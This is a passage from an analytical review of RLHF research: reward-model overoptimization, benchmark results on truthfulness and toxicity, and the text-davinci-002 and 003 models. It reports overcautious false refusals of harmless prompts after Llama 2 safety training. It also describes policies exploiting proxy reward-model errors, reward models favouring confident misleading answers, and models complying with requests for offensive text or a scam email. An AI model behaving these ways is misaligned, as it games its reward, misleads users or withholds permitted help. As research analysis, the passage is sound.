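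Training proxy reward models on more data led to better gold scores. Proxies of every size learned almost nothing from fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, and all of them improved above that. Using four times as many comparisons helped substantially, but training on the same comparisons four times instead of once made no difference, so the gain came from new information rather than longer training.

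More data also delayed the point at which optimization begins to do harm. For best-of-n, Gao and colleagues found that the gold score follows

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad d = \sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$$

where $d$ measures how far the answers have moved from the starting model's, $\alpha$ is the rate of improvement at the start and $\beta$ is the rate at which errors in the proxy eat into it. The score peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$, where it equals $\alpha^2/4\beta$, and falls after that. If more data halved $\beta$ and left $\alpha$ alone, the peak would be twice as high and twice as far away. The actual effect of data on the two coefficients was less tidy than this, and the researchers give no formula for it.

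Gao and colleagues also found only weak evidence that two proxy reward models with the same loss on held-out comparisons withstand optimization equally well when one is larger and the other was trained on more data. If they did, a team could judge a reward model almost entirely by its held-out performance.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, worked out the effect of data that the 2022 paper had left open. Their starting point is a limit on how much any method can gain from $M$ comparisons:

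$$\Delta \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2pM)\}}$$

Here $\Delta$ is the gain in true reward over the starting model, $\sigma$ is the spread of true rewards among possible answers, $K$ is the allowed KL divergence, and $p$ is the share of answers relevant to any one prompt. The reasoning is that $M$ comparisons can involve at most $2M$ answers, and the best of $N$ draws from a normal distribution is only about $\sqrt{2\ln N}$ standard deviations above the average. If every answer were relevant to every prompt, 10,000 comparisons could support a gain of at most 4.5 standard deviations, and a million at most 5.4. The formula implies that a team with little data should not move its model far from the starting point, because the gain stops growing past a certain KL divergence.

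Their experiments fit this shape. The researchers trained proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 pairs labeled by a 70B reward model. The best gold score each proxy could reach grew roughly with $\sqrt{\ln M}$, where $M$ is the number of pairs. This fitted far better than $M$ or $\sqrt{M}$, but for the smallest proxy it fitted hardly better than $\ln M$ (an $R^2$ of 0.992 against 0.990). The pattern held when noise flipped a third of the labels, although the fit was looser.

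This is limited evidence about RLHF with human labelers. Aouad and colleagues kept 300 comparisons per prompt and grew the dataset by adding prompts, from two to 1,000, so the curve combines the effects of more comparisons and more varied prompts. They used best-of-n with up to 8,192 answers and a reweighting of sampled answers that imitates ideal reinforcement learning, without training a chat model. In both sets of experiments, more data gave a better reward model and a better final result, which supports Meta's claim. But a model supplied the preferences each time, and real labelers are less consistent and have blind spots of their own.

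### When a more accurate reward model doesn't help

Stiennon and colleagues tested overoptimization with human labelers. They trained summarization models against one reward model with progressively weaker KL penalties, then had labelers compare the models' summaries with those written by Reddit users. Labelers' preference for the models' summaries first rose and then fell, while the reward model predicted continued improvement. At the weakest penalties, its predictions were negatively correlated with labelers' preferences.

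A reward model can be nearly as accurate as people on average and still favor length more than they do. When labelers made small edits to improve summaries, the 6.7B reward model preferred the edited version 82.8% of the time, close to the 84.1% for a separate group of people. But when the edit shortened the summary, the reward model preferred it only 62.6% of the time, against 76.4% for people. PPO can push toward longer answers in every reply it trains on, so a bias that barely affects the reward model's overall accuracy can have a large effect on the trained model.

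Anthropic's reward model had a similar bias toward confident answers. It scored 86% on a set of comparisons about helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, where people averaged 75%. Bai and colleagues looked at the three cases it got most confidently wrong, and in all three it scored a thorough but misleading answer higher than an admission of ignorance. One of the misleading answers gave the number of electoral votes needed to win an American presidential election as 250, when the real number is 270.

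Accuracy can also understate how much a reward model has improved. When Meta added a term to its safety reward model's training loss that taught it to recognize unsafe answers, accuracy rose only from 63.7% to 64.5%, but the share of unsafe answers it caught at a fixed threshold rose from 73.0% to 90.4%.

*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) most directly tests whether a reward model's benchmark score predicts the quality of the assistant trained with it. The researchers trained the same base model with different reward models and compared the resulting assistants on Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors vote between two anonymous answers. Among the strongest reward models, higher scores on the RewardBench benchmark correlated with worse assistants.

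Reward models near the top of a benchmark differ little from one another, so the correlation can easily turn negative when the benchmark measures something slightly different from what visitors like, even if accuracy isn't harmful. RewardBench also includes pairs in which someone wrote a deliberately misleading answer or planted a bug in code. In RLHF, a reward model has to rank answers that one model wrote to one prompt, and these usually differ in subtler ways.

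Frick and colleagues built a test with 32 answers from the same model to each question, where a program or an answer key can check which are right. Nemotron-4-340B-Reward picked the correct answer from a pair 70% of the time on general knowledge questions but 49% of the time on coding problems, which is no better than chance. On the coding problems, many reward models chose worse answers as the number of candidates grew. Many labelers favor longer answers, but a baseline that apparently just did the same was right on only 31% of the coding pairs, which is worse than chance.

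A team choosing between two reward models whose accuracy on held-out comparisons differs by one percentage point would learn more by training an assistant with each and asking people which assistant they prefer. The early assistant papers rarely did this because it takes far more work than computing accuracy.

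## Truthfulness and toxicity before and after RLHF

Truthfulness and toxicity benchmarks provide a check on RLHF that doesn't depend on labelers' preferences. Early papers reported gains on both, but their headline figures compare an RLHF model with a pretrained one, so the gains include whatever supervised fine-tuning (SFT) had already achieved. InstructGPT is a partial exception because OpenAI also published scores for its SFT-only models. The RLHF models scored better on truthful answers to misleading questions, but the SFT models invented facts less often and did better on most of the toxicity tests.

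### What the tests measure

Nakano and colleagues compared WebGPT with plain GPT-3 on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions with 817 short questions, such as whether coughing can stop a heart attack. Graders mark whether each answer is true and whether it is informative. They mark both because "I have no comment" counts as true, so an uninformative model can score very well on truthfulness.

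RealToxicityPrompts contains sentence openings, some of them offensive. The model continues each one, and an automatic tool called the Perspective API scores the continuation for toxicity. ToxiGen tests for hateful language about particular groups of people, and Meta reports the percentage of a model's outputs that an automatic metric rates as toxic.

Ouyang and colleagues also asked labelers to flag hallucinations in closed-domain tasks, such as summarization, where the answer should contain only information from the prompt. This tests faithfulness to a source but does not cover false claims about the world in open-ended answers.

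### InstructGPT's answers to misleading questions

Ouyang and colleagues write in their introduction that InstructGPT gives truthful and informative answers "about twice as often as GPT-3", but their results section calls the improvements "small but significant". The appendix scores for every model show how both descriptions could come from the same project. These are the 175B models' results, in percent.

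| Prompt | Measure | GPT-3 | SFT-only | PPO | PPO-ptx |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six example questions and answers | True | 28.4 | 51.5 | 75.5 | 71.2 |
| | True and informative | 25.1 | 27.1 | 75.2 | 68.9 |
| Instruction to avoid myths | True | 57.0 | 66.5 | 87.9 | 81.5 |
| | True and informative | 22.6 | 25.7 | 38.2 | 49.4 |
| Both | True | 43.8 | 85.2 | 94.4 | 61.0 |
| | True and informative | 24.2 | 20.6 | 58.8 | 31.5 |

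The instruction also tells the model to reply "I have no comment" unless it is completely certain.

InstructGPT's advantage over GPT-3 in truthfulness depends heavily on the prompt and the size of the model. At 175B with example questions in the prompt, InstructGPT gives true and informative answers 2.7 times as often as GPT-3. At 1.3B with both the examples and the instruction, it does so only 1.1 times as often. Averaged over all three sizes and all three prompts, GPT-3 gives such answers 22% of the time and InstructGPT 40%. OpenAI's announcement has similar figures, 22.4% and 41.3%, so "about twice" is a fair summary of the average.

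Calling the improvement "small" is harder to defend, at least for the larger models. The results section describes human ratings, while the grades in the appendix come from language models trained to judge the answers, and the two sets of grades may have differed. Ouyang and colleagues also note in the results section that the 1.3B InstructGPT did slightly worse than GPT-3 of the same size. The improvement is probably large at 175B and doubtful at 1.3B.

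The SFT-only models did little better than GPT-3 at giving answers that were both true and informative. Their nine-way average is 26%, while the announcement gives 20.6%, slightly below GPT-3. SFT made the 175B model's answers true more often, but when the prompt included examples, nearly half of its true answers were uninformative. RLHF raised the share of answers that were both true and informative.

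The 42-point gap between SFT and PPO-ptx in the second row of the table is the best evidence in the InstructGPT paper that RLHF improved something other than approval. With 817 questions, a score near 50% has a standard error of about 1.7 percentage points, so the gap is far too large to be noise. However, the two models were trained on different data. Simple open questions made up 12.4% of the customer prompts used for the reward model. If the share was the same among the SFT model's customer prompts, labelers wrote answers to about 180 such questions but ranked answers to about 3,300. Labelers also wrote some questions of their own for SFT, which narrows the difference, but training on more good answers to factual questions might have raised the SFT score too.

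TruthfulQA is also biased against GPT-3, because its creators chose some of the questions that GPT-3 had answered incorrectly. When Ouyang and colleagues repeated the comparison on the remaining questions, InstructGPT's lead over GPT-3 shrank by only a couple of points. The bias should matter even less when comparing SFT with RLHF, since OpenAI fine-tuned both models from GPT-3.

Mixing pretraining updates into PPO (PPO-ptx) reduced truthfulness. Averaged over the nine cases, plain PPO gave true and informative answers 56% of the time, compared with 40% for PPO-ptx. The gap was widest for the 1.3B model with both the examples and the instruction, at 79% against 24%. A plausible reason is that the pretraining data is ordinary internet text, which contains the misconceptions that TruthfulQA tests for. OpenAI seems to have given up some truthfulness to recover the reading and translation scores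 that had fallen under plain PPO.

Models often admitted ignorance when the prompt told them to. With the instruction alone, half of the 175B PPO model's answers were true but uninformative. With both the instruction and examples, the SFT model gave true answers more often than InstructGPT (85% against 61%), but fewer answers that were both true and informative. Ranking those two models by truthfulness alone would therefore give the wrong order for most uses.

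TruthfulQA misses some kinds of falsehood. When the researchers asked InstructGPT why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it gave several theories, attributing one to "some experts", and then said that no hard scientific evidence supports any of them. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that it accepts false premises because few prompts in its training data contained them. They also print GPT-3's answer, which is nonsense too, but they do not print the SFT model's answer.

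### Invented facts

The InstructGPT paper's introduction gives hallucination rates of 21% for InstructGPT and 41% for GPT-3. The SFT-only model appears in the paper's chart but not in that sentence. OpenAI's announcement gives rates for all three models.

| Share of answers on customer prompts (%) | GPT-3 | SFT-only | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contained invented facts (closed-domain tasks) | 41.4 | 7.8 | 17.2 |
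| Appropriate for a customer assistant | 81.1 | 88.0 | 90.2 |

The announcement gives InstructGPT's hallucination rate as 17.2%, while the paper gives 21%, and neither explains the difference. Supervised fine-tuning alone cut GPT-3's hallucination rate by about four fifths, but by either figure InstructGPT hallucinated more than twice as often as the supervised model. Some commentators have concluded that RLHF makes hallucination worse.

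The rates may partly reflect the length of the answers, because a longer answer has more chances to include something false. Suppose every stretch of text the length of an SFT answer has the same chance $h$ of containing an invention, and that these chances are independent. An answer $k$ times as long then contains at least one invention with probability

$$P = 1 - (1-h)^k$$

With $h = 7.8\%$ and $k = 2.2$, this gives 16.4%, close to InstructGPT's 17.2%. The 2.2 is a shaky estimate of how much longer InstructGPT's answers were than the SFT model's, because it is the ratio of InstructGPT's word count to the labelers' in the five examples the paper prints. Still, RLHF could have doubled the hallucination rate by making answers longer, without making any given sentence less reliable. GPT-3's answers would have to be 6.6 times as long as the SFT model's to reach 41.4% this way, so length is a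 poor explanation for GPT-3's rate.

The SFT model was safer for writing summaries, and a customer may not care why a longer answer contains made-up information. Closed-domain tasks were a small part of the test, so a large difference on them could have had little effect on InstructGPT's overall win rate.

SFT can itself cause factual errors. *A Closer Look at the Limitations of Instruction Tuning* (2024) finds that fine-tuning all of a model's parameters on example answers degrades its knowledge and makes hallucination more likely. The hallucinations consist of words borrowed from the training examples. LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged, taught models little beyond the style of the examples. Full fine-tuning led models to copy the data more deeply, which usually made their answers less accurate.

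One common explanation for errors like these is that a demonstration can contain facts the model never learned in pretraining. Supervised training still rewards the model for producing those facts, so it learns to make claims that its pretraining doesn't support. The same could happen in RLHF if labelers keep preferring answers with details the model can't reliably supply. InstructGPT's hallucination test wouldn't detect either problem because the prompt supplied all the facts, and an SFT model can be faithful to a document it is given but unreliable without one.

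About three quarters of InstructGPT's gain over GPT-3 on appropriateness came from SFT (6.9 of 9.1 points). OpenAI also had labelers flag sexual or violent content, encouragement of abuse and denigration of protected groups. InstructGPT and GPT-3 produced such content equally rarely on customers' prompts, so InstructGPT showed no significant improvement.

### Toxicity depends on the instruction

Ouyang and colleagues ran RealToxicityPrompts with the sentence alone, with an instruction to complete it in a polite, respectful and unbiased manner, and with an instruction to use maximally biased and offensive language. These are the average Perspective API scores for the 175B models, where lower is less toxic.

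| Instruction | GPT-3 | SFT-only | PPO | PPO-ptx |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.231 | 0.211 | 0.228 | 0.234 |
| Be respectful | 0.233 | 0.199 | 0.205 | 0.196 |
| Be offensive | 0.285 | 0.256 | 0.427 | 0.400 |

The researchers chose 5,000 prompts spread evenly from harmless to very toxic. The standard test includes fewer toxic prompts, so every score is higher than it would be on that test.

InstructGPT reportedly produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when instructed to be respectful, but this advantage disappeared when the models were given no instruction. In the table, InstructGPT's average toxicity score under the respectful instruction is only 16% lower than GPT-3's. The two figures can differ because the number of clearly toxic outputs can fall faster than the average score.

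The SFT-only model achieved almost the same reduction. Its toxicity score under the respectful instruction was 15% below GPT-3's, and RLHF lowered it by a further 0.003, which is negligible. OpenAI's announcement gives the same scores, 0.233 for GPT-3, 0.199 for SFT and 0.196 for RLHF, under a note that the results combine all model sizes. They match the 175B models exactly, so the note seems to be wrong for that row. Across three model sizes and three instructions, the SFT model scored lower than PPO-ptx in seven of the nine cases.

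When told to be offensive, InstructGPT was 40% more toxic than GPT-3, and the 6B version was almost twice as toxic as its GPT-3 counterpart. RLHF had made the model better at following instructions, including instructions to be offensive. Changing the instruction from respectful to offensive raised InstructGPT's toxicity score by 0.204, compared with 0.057 for the SFT model and 0.052 for GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues say that perhaps the greatest limitation of their models is that, in most cases, they do what the user asks even if it could cause harm. The researchers had told labelers to put helpfulness first when producing the training data, and they left refusals to later work.

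Labelers also judged continuations that the 175B GPT-3, SFT and PPO-ptx models wrote for 1,729 of the prompts. They rated each continuation's toxicity, its toxicity relative to what the prompt would lead one to expect, and how naturally it followed the prompt. As with the automatic scores, InstructGPT was less toxic than GPT-3 when told to be respectful and about as toxic otherwise. All the models were less toxic than the labelers expected from the prompts.

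The SFT model was the least toxic, but it was also the least preferred, and its continuations fit their prompts worst. Ouyang and colleagues suggest that it may have written very short or degenerate text. Labelers had instructions to rank a slightly less toxic continuation above a slightly more plausible one if both were plausible. The SFT model came last even under this rule, so many of its continuations were probably not plausible.

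Labelers rated the SFT model poorly here, but on customer prompts they preferred it to GPT-3. The task here is to continue a given text, which is what pretrained models learn to do, while OpenAI's demonstrations mostly taught other things. PPO-ptx training included ordinary text throughout, and an SFT model trained on some of the same text might have written more natural continuations and perhaps more toxic ones.

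### Bias scores and certainty

To test for bias, Ouyang and colleagues used pairs of sentences that differ in one detail, such as whether a mechanic is "he" or "she". If the model's probabilities for the two sentences are $p$ and $1-p$ after rescaling them to add up to 1, the score is their entropy in bits:

$$H = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

A model that gives both versions equal probability ($p = 0.5$) scores 1, while a model that gives all the probability to one version scores 0. The researchers treat a lower score as a sign of more bias.

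On Winogender, which tests gender bias, the 175B GPT-3 had an entropy of 0.735, the SFT model 0.503, plain PPO 0.618 and PPO-ptx 0.737, with lower entropy indicating more bias. An entropy of 0.737 corresponds to a split of about 79 to 21 between the two versions of a sentence, and 0.503 to about 89 to 11. The order was similar on CrowS-Pairs, which also covers other stereotypes, with SFT lowest at 0.241 and the rest between 0.326 and 0.413. InstructGPT didn't improve on GPT-3, and the supervised model looked worse than either. Telling InstructGPT to be respectful made it more biased by this measure on both sets.

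The entropy score is the same whether a model gives "he" or "she" an 89% chance for every mechanic, so it doesn't show whether a bias is stereotypical. Ouyang and colleagues found no clear pattern in the bias, and think the trained models may be more certain of their outputs whether or not these are stereotypical.

The long training of OpenAI's SFT baseline could account for the extra certainty. Its loss on held-out demonstrations rose after the first pass through the training data, as happens when a model becomes overconfident in the answers it has seen. PPO started from a model trained for far fewer passes. If so, the SFT model's poor bias scores reflect one training choice, and a shorter supervised run would have scored closer to GPT-3. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) raises the same issue for a stronger model.

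### GPT-4's truthfulness and calibration

The GPT-4 report compares the pretrained base model with the version trained with RLHF. On TruthfulQA, the base model was only slightly better than GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, while the RLHF version was much better. The base model was also well calibrated, meaning that its confidence in an answer to a multiple-choice exam question generally matched its chance of being right. It lost much of this calibration after the additional training. Neither comparison includes the model after SFT alone, so the report doesn't show how much SFT and RLHF each contributed to the gain or the loss.

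A small example shows why reinforcement learning might damage calibration. Suppose the evidence supports option A with 70% probability and option B with 30%. Pretraining minimizes the expected loss

$$-0.7\ln p - 0.3\ln(1-p)$$

where $p$ is the probability the model gives to A, and the minimum is at $p = 0.7$. Now suppose that training instead gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The expected reward is

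$$0.7p + 0.3(1-p) = 0.3 + 0.4p$$

which is largest at $p = 1$. A model that always answers A is right 70% of the time, and a model that answers A 70% of the time is right only 58% of the time. Reinforcement learning therefore pushes toward certainty even when the evidence is mixed, and the KL penalty only holds it back. The bias scores suggest that heavy supervised training can do something similar, so the loss of calibration in GPT-4 doesn't have to come from the RL stage.

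### Llama 2 before and after all of its fine-tuning

Touvron and colleagues report much larger changes than OpenAI did. The table gives scores for the pretrained models and Llama 2-Chat. The TruthfulQA score is the percentage of answers that were both true and informative.

| Size | TruthfulQA, pretrained | TruthfulQA, chat | ToxiGen, pretrained | ToxiGen, chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 33.29 | 57.04 | 21.25 | 0.00 |
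| 13B | 41.86 | 62.18 | 26.10 | 0.00 |
| 34B | 43.45 | 67.20 | 21.19 | 0.02 |
| 70B | 50.18 | 64.14 | 24.60 | 0.01 |

Neither set of results includes an SFT-only model. The chat models went through supervised training, several rounds of RLHF and safety context distillation, in which the model learns to imitate the safer answers it gives after a prompt such as "You are a safe and responsible assistant". The 14-point gain in truthfulness at 70B and the disappearance of toxic output can therefore only be attributed to the whole process.

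Falcon-7B and MPT-7B, open models from other developers that appear in the same results, give a rough idea of what instruction tuning achieves without RLHF. Each has an "instruct" version trained on example answers. Their TruthfulQA scores rose only slightly with this training (25.95 to 28.03 for Falcon, 29.13 to 29.99 for MPT), while toxic output on ToxiGen fell from 14.53% to 7.89% for Falcon and from 22.32% to 16.33% for MPT. Llama 2-Chat improved far more on both benchmarks.

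That difference could come from RLHF or from the supervised examples. Meta's annotators wrote prompts designed to provoke unsafe answers and then wrote safe replies to them, and these went into the supervised training set. Touvron and colleagues report that the model generalized from these demonstrations early in development and often wrote more detailed safe responses than the average annotator. They stopped collecting demonstrations after a few thousand and relied on RLHF from then on. The supervised model was evidently already fairly safe, so a good part of the fall in ToxiGen scores probably happened before RLHF began.

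RLHF's effect on truthfulness is less certain. InstructGPT's SFT models gained almost nothing on true and informative answers, which is weak evidence that RLHF produced more of Llama 2's gain of 14 to 24 points. The evidence is weak because Meta used twice as many demonstrations and Llama 2 was a much better pretrained model than GPT-3.

Human raters also judged Llama 2-Chat's answers to roughly 2,000 adversarial prompts, but only against models from other developers. Three annotators rated each answer from 1 to 5, and a majority rating of 1 or 2 counted as a violation. Llama 2-Chat had about as many violations as the other models, or fewer. Touvron and colleagues warn that their content standards probably favor their own models.

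A model can score well on safety by saying little, as Falcon did. Its answers were usually one or two sentences long, and its violation rate was similar to that of the 34B Llama 2-Chat (the two rates were 3.88% and 4.45%). But its average rating was much lower, because raters gave many of its answers a 3, meaning safe but unhelpful. Short answers may also have given OpenAI's SFT baseline some advantage on toxicity and invented facts.

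### Two experiments on safety training

Touvron and colleagues ran two experiments to isolate the effect of safety training. The first compared two intermediate versions of Llama 2-Chat, one trained with adversarial prompts during RLHF and one without. Meta's safety reward model scored both versions' answers to a safety test set, and its helpfulness reward model scored their answers to a helpfulness test set. Adding adversarial prompts raised the safety scores, most of all for answers that had scored very badly, and left the helpfulness scores about the same.

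Both versions had been through RLHF, so the experiment shows the effect of adding safety to an existing RLHF stage. It doesn't show how the result compares with an SFT model, or with SFT on more safe demonstrations. All the scores also came from reward models of the same kind that training had optimized against.

The paper illustrates the change with answers from a supervised version, SFT-v2, and the final RLHF version. When asked for a scam email requesting $10,000, SFT-v2 wrote one from a supposed robbery victim, while the final version refused. One prompt can't show how often each version refuses such requests, and several rounds of training separated the two versions.

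In the second experiment the researchers kept about 900,000 helpfulness examples fixed and varied the amount of safety data.

| Share of safety data used | Approximate number of safety examples |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0 |
| 1% | 1,000 |
| 10% | 10,000 |
| 25% | 25,000 |
| 50% | 50,000 |
| 100% | 100,000 |

Touvron and colleagues trained six models, each on a different mixture of safety and helpfulness data, and scored them all with the same two reward models. As the share of safety data increased, the average safety score rose and the least safe answers gradually disappeared. The average helpfulness score stayed level, which they think is because the model already had plenty of helpfulness data.

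This experiment tested supervised fine-tuning, not reinforcement learning, although Touvron and colleagues describe it as varying the safety data "used in the RLHF stage". They write that they followed the procedure from their section on supervised fine-tuning and trained the pretrained model for two passes through the data. The million examples can't be human demonstrations, since Meta collected only 27,540 of those. They were probably answers that annotators or a reward model had picked as the best of several, as in rejection sampling fine-tuning.

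If so, the experiment is evidence that supervised training on well-chosen answers can greatly improve safety scores without PPO. The comparisons would still matter, because they were used to choose which answers to keep. The experiment also shows that the amount of safety data makes a big difference by itself, so an SFT-only baseline with a few thousand safe demonstrations would differ from an RLHF model with many times as much safety data for that reason alone.

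### Refusals of harmless requests

Reward scores averaged over a test set can hide rare failures. Touvron and colleagues noticed that models with more safety training answered some ordinary questions too cautiously, so they trained a classifier to detect refusals and counted the unreasonable ones, excluding cases such as a chatbot declining to join a video call.

False refusals became more common as the share of safety data rose. On the helpfulness test set they remained rare, at about 0.05% of answers even with all the safety data, which is too small a change to show up in an average helpfulness score. The rate was much higher on 210 harmless prompts that the researchers had written to look dangerous, such as a request for a "Christmas Crack" recipe. Words like "bomb" also led the model to refuse harmless requests.

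The helpfulness set probably understates the problem for some users, such as those who ask about medicine, chemistry or crime fiction, because they use alarming words more often than average. The 210 prompts certainly overstate it for most users.

Context distillation made the problem worse when Meta applied it to ordinary prompts, and it could produce vague answers even to adversarial ones. The team therefore used it only on adversarial prompts and kept the new answer only when the safety reward model scored it higher than the original.

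The false-refusal experiment varied the safety data but did not compare an SFT-only model with its RLHF successor. A supervised model trained on the same million examples would presumably also refuse too often, and going by the paper's description of the procedure, the six models may have been supervised models of this kind.

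## Released models trained by different routes

Outsiders cannot rerun OpenAI's or Anthropic's training, but they can compare the models that companies release. These comparisons are observational because the developer chose the pretrained model, the data and the training method together. The most discussed case is a pair of OpenAI models from 2022, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003. OpenAI trained the first with supervised fine-tuning and the second with PPO, so comparing them seems to show what reinforcement learning added.

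### How a supervised model passed for an RLHF model

In January 2022, OpenAI announced that its InstructGPT models had become the default on its API and named RLHF as the core technique behind them. In a footnote, it said that the API versions used the same human feedback data with a "similar but slightly different training method", which it promised to describe later. text-davinci-002 came out after this announcement, and many people assumed that it was an RLHF model too.

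This assumption misled at least one line of research. A researcher who writes as Janus noticed that 002 was oddly confident in particular continuations and kept drifting toward the same few kinds of text, and published these observations as mysteries of "mode collapse due to RLHF" (mode collapse is a loss of variety in a model's outputs). *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse* withdrew the explanation, which Janus had discussed for months with dozens of people without anyone objecting. 002 showed this behavior without PPO, much as InstructGPT's SFT baseline had the most lopsided scores on the bias tests. The explanation had been easy to believe because reinforcement learning does push models toward certainty.

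OpenAI settled the question in late 2022 by publishing a model index for researchers. The company has since withdrawn the index, but CSDN, a Chinese site for programmers, has a translated copy titled *GPT3.5, InstructGPT和ChatGPT的关系*.

| API model | Method | What it learned from |
|---|---|---|
| davinci-instruct-beta | SFT | Demonstrations |
| text-davinci-001 and text-davinci-002 | FeedME ("feedback made easy") | Demonstrations, plus model answers that labelers rated 7 out of 7 |
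| text-davinci-003 | PPO | A reward model trained on comparisons |

OpenAI's model index listed davinci-instruct-beta as the API model closest to the InstructGPT paper's 175B SFT model, and gave no close match for the 175B InstructGPT model. Researchers who tested "InstructGPT" through the API before text-davinci-003 came out were therefore probably testing supervised models.

Some readers later accused OpenAI of lying by letting people believe for about ten months that its API models were the ones in the paper, and they challenged others to name anyone who had read the announcement correctly. Others replied that OpenAI never explicitly said 002 was the paper's model, and that individual researchers did correct the mistake, though the company did little to help. The footnote counts in OpenAI's favor, but "slightly different" is a poor description of a method that leaves out reinforcement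 learning when the main text presents RLHF as the core technique. The announcement was misleading, but the public record doesn't show whether anyone meant it to be.

### How close FeedME is to RLHF

FeedME uses human ratings, so 002 is not an example of imitation learning from human writing alone. From OpenAI's description, its training loss amounts to

$$L(\phi) = -\sum_i w_i \log \pi_\phi(y_i \mid x_i)$$

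where $w_i$ is 1 if answer $y_i$ is a demonstration or a model answer that labelers rated 7 out of 7, and 0 if it is a model answer with a lower rating. This is the ordinary SFT loss, with labelers deciding which model answers count. Simple reinforcement learning algorithms also multiply the log-probability of an answer by its reward, so some researchers classify FeedME as a kind of reinforcement learning. Others find this use of the term confusing.

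FeedME and PPO differ in what they can learn from ratings. FeedME gives zero weight to both an answer rated 6 and an answer rated 1, so the model learns nothing about why one is worse. It also gives equal weight to two answers rated 7, even if labelers would clearly prefer one. A model trained this way should write typical 7-rated answers, while PPO keeps pushing the model toward whatever the reward model scores highest, including answers it scores highly by mistake.

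FeedME is close to the control that Ouyang and colleagues left out, an SFT model fine-tuned on the answers labelers liked best. But comparing text-davinci-002 with text-davinci-003 is a poor substitute for that experiment, because two problems bias the comparison in opposite directions.

The first is the source of the 7-rated answers. A comment on *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse* quotes Jan Leike, one of the leaders of the InstructGPT team, as saying they came from a mix of previously trained models, with few if any from base models. He did not specify how OpenAI had trained those earlier models. If some of them had been through RLHF, 002 learned some of RLHF's effects by imitating their answers, and comparing it with 003 would understate what RLHF adds.

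The second is that OpenAI generally trained each model on the best data available at the time, and it warned in the index that even models with the same training method might have different data. 003 came later, so it probably had newer or better data, which would make RLHF look more useful than it was. OpenAI also called 003 an improvement on 002 without saying whether PPO had started from 002 or from another supervised model.

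### Tests of 002 against 003

Scale AI's *How Much Better is OpenAI's Newest GPT-3 Model?* compared the two models shortly after 003's release. Scale, a data-labeling company, had supplied human feedback for 003 and was promoting its own evaluation software, so it had an interest in the result, though not all of its findings favored the new model.

In one test, both models labeled 250 Yelp reviews as positive, negative or neutral. With four labeled examples in the prompt, 002 got 91.6% right and 003 got 87.2%, a difference of 11 reviews that could be chance. With no examples, 003 scored "more than 30% higher" than 002 and about as well as 002 did with examples. That puts 002's accuracy without examples somewhere around 60% or 70%, depending on whether the figure means 30 percentage points or 30 percent. So the clearest gain was in following an instruction without examples.

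Scale's workers also judged 100 explanations of the models' answers and preferred 003's about 75% of the time, even though only 002 had an example to follow. When asked for poems, 003 could rhyme and came closer to iambic pentameter, while 002 mostly failed at both.

003 also wrote more. Its summaries of 60 Wikipedia introductions were about 65% longer than 002's, and when asked for a single sentence, it averaged 42 words to 002's 23. Scale AI judged the extra text usually helpful but wordy. If judges again pick the longer of two equally good answers 60% of the time when it is twice as long, they would pick one that is 65% longer about 57% of the time. If 003's explanations were longer by the same proportion, length would account for about a quarter of their advantage, measured as a reward gap.

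003 looked less impressive on academic benchmarks. Researchers ran six OpenAI models, from the original GPT-3 to the model behind ChatGPT, on 21 language-understanding datasets and found that overall ability did not rise steadily from one model to the next, especially after OpenAI introduced RLHF. Like the tasks in FLAN and T0, these datasets mostly have fixed correct answers, so they are a poor test of whether RLHF produces answers people like.

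*Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (HELM, 2022) was a wider test. It defined 16 core scenarios and seven kinds of metric, including accuracy, calibration and toxicity, and measured 98 of the 112 combinations of scenario and metric. It came out shortly before 003, so its original results don't include that model.

Outsiders can no longer fill the gaps by running new tests on text-davinci-003. In *GPT-4 API general availability*, OpenAI told developers to move to a replacement by January 4, 2024. The replacement, gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, was "trained similarly to text-davinci-003", but that doesn't make it the same model.

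### Christiano's assessment and the objections to it

In an online discussion in early 2023, Paul Christiano, first author of the 2017 paper on learning from human preferences, said he thought the qualitative difference between 002 and 003 was modest. He said he had seen head-to-head comparisons that suggested real but modest effects. He also thought ChatGPT would have had a very similar impact if OpenAI had trained it by supervised learning on good dialogues. In his view, ChatGPT caused a stir because people had underestimated what language models could already do.

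The discussion was about whether research on RLHF had sped up investment in AI. Christiano was defending work he had helped to start, and the defense is easier if RLHF made little difference. But he still said that supervised fine-tuning was worse than RLHF. OpenAI's models page, copied in *openai models overview gpt 3 vs 4* (2023), similarly described 002 as similar in capability to 003 but trained with supervised fine-tuning.

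Christiano's main critic in the discussion argued that writing good dialogues for supervised training would have taken far more work and given OpenAI less control over details such as keeping the model away from controversial statements. The critic saw such statements as the biggest problem with earlier chatbots. Christiano thought the bigger problem was that those chatbots ran on much weaker models.

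The argument then turned to Bing Chat, the Microsoft chatbot notorious in February 2023 for its hostile replies. The writer Gwern had guessed that Microsoft trained it without RLHF. If so, the critic said, supervised training had produced a product that could not be sold, while OpenAI's RLHF had produced one that could. The reply was that Microsoft had probably just done its supervised training badly, since 002 also had no RLHF and repeated itself far less. The critic accepted poor data as a plausible explanation, but offered to bet that more supervised training alone would still leave much worse failures than ChatGPT's.

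Another participant guessed that RLHF does less to improve a model's good answers than to help it avoid bad ones, and that companies decide what to release largely by how well a model avoids bad answers. Such a benefit would barely change average win rates. Suppose two models are equal except that one gives a disastrous reply to 1% of prompts and the other to 0.1%. The safer model wins the extra 0.9% of prompts outright instead of half of them, so its win rate is 50.45%. That difference still matters a great deal to a company with millions of users.

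Christiano's claim about the pair holds up reasonably well for everyday tasks, given Scale's mixed results and how much human judgment went into FeedME. His claim about ChatGPT is harder to assess because nobody trained the supervised version. One participant who used the API most days said the big jump in quality came with 002, not 003. This is weaker support than it sounds, since OpenAI built 002 on a newer pretrained model than the original GPT-3.

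### LIMA

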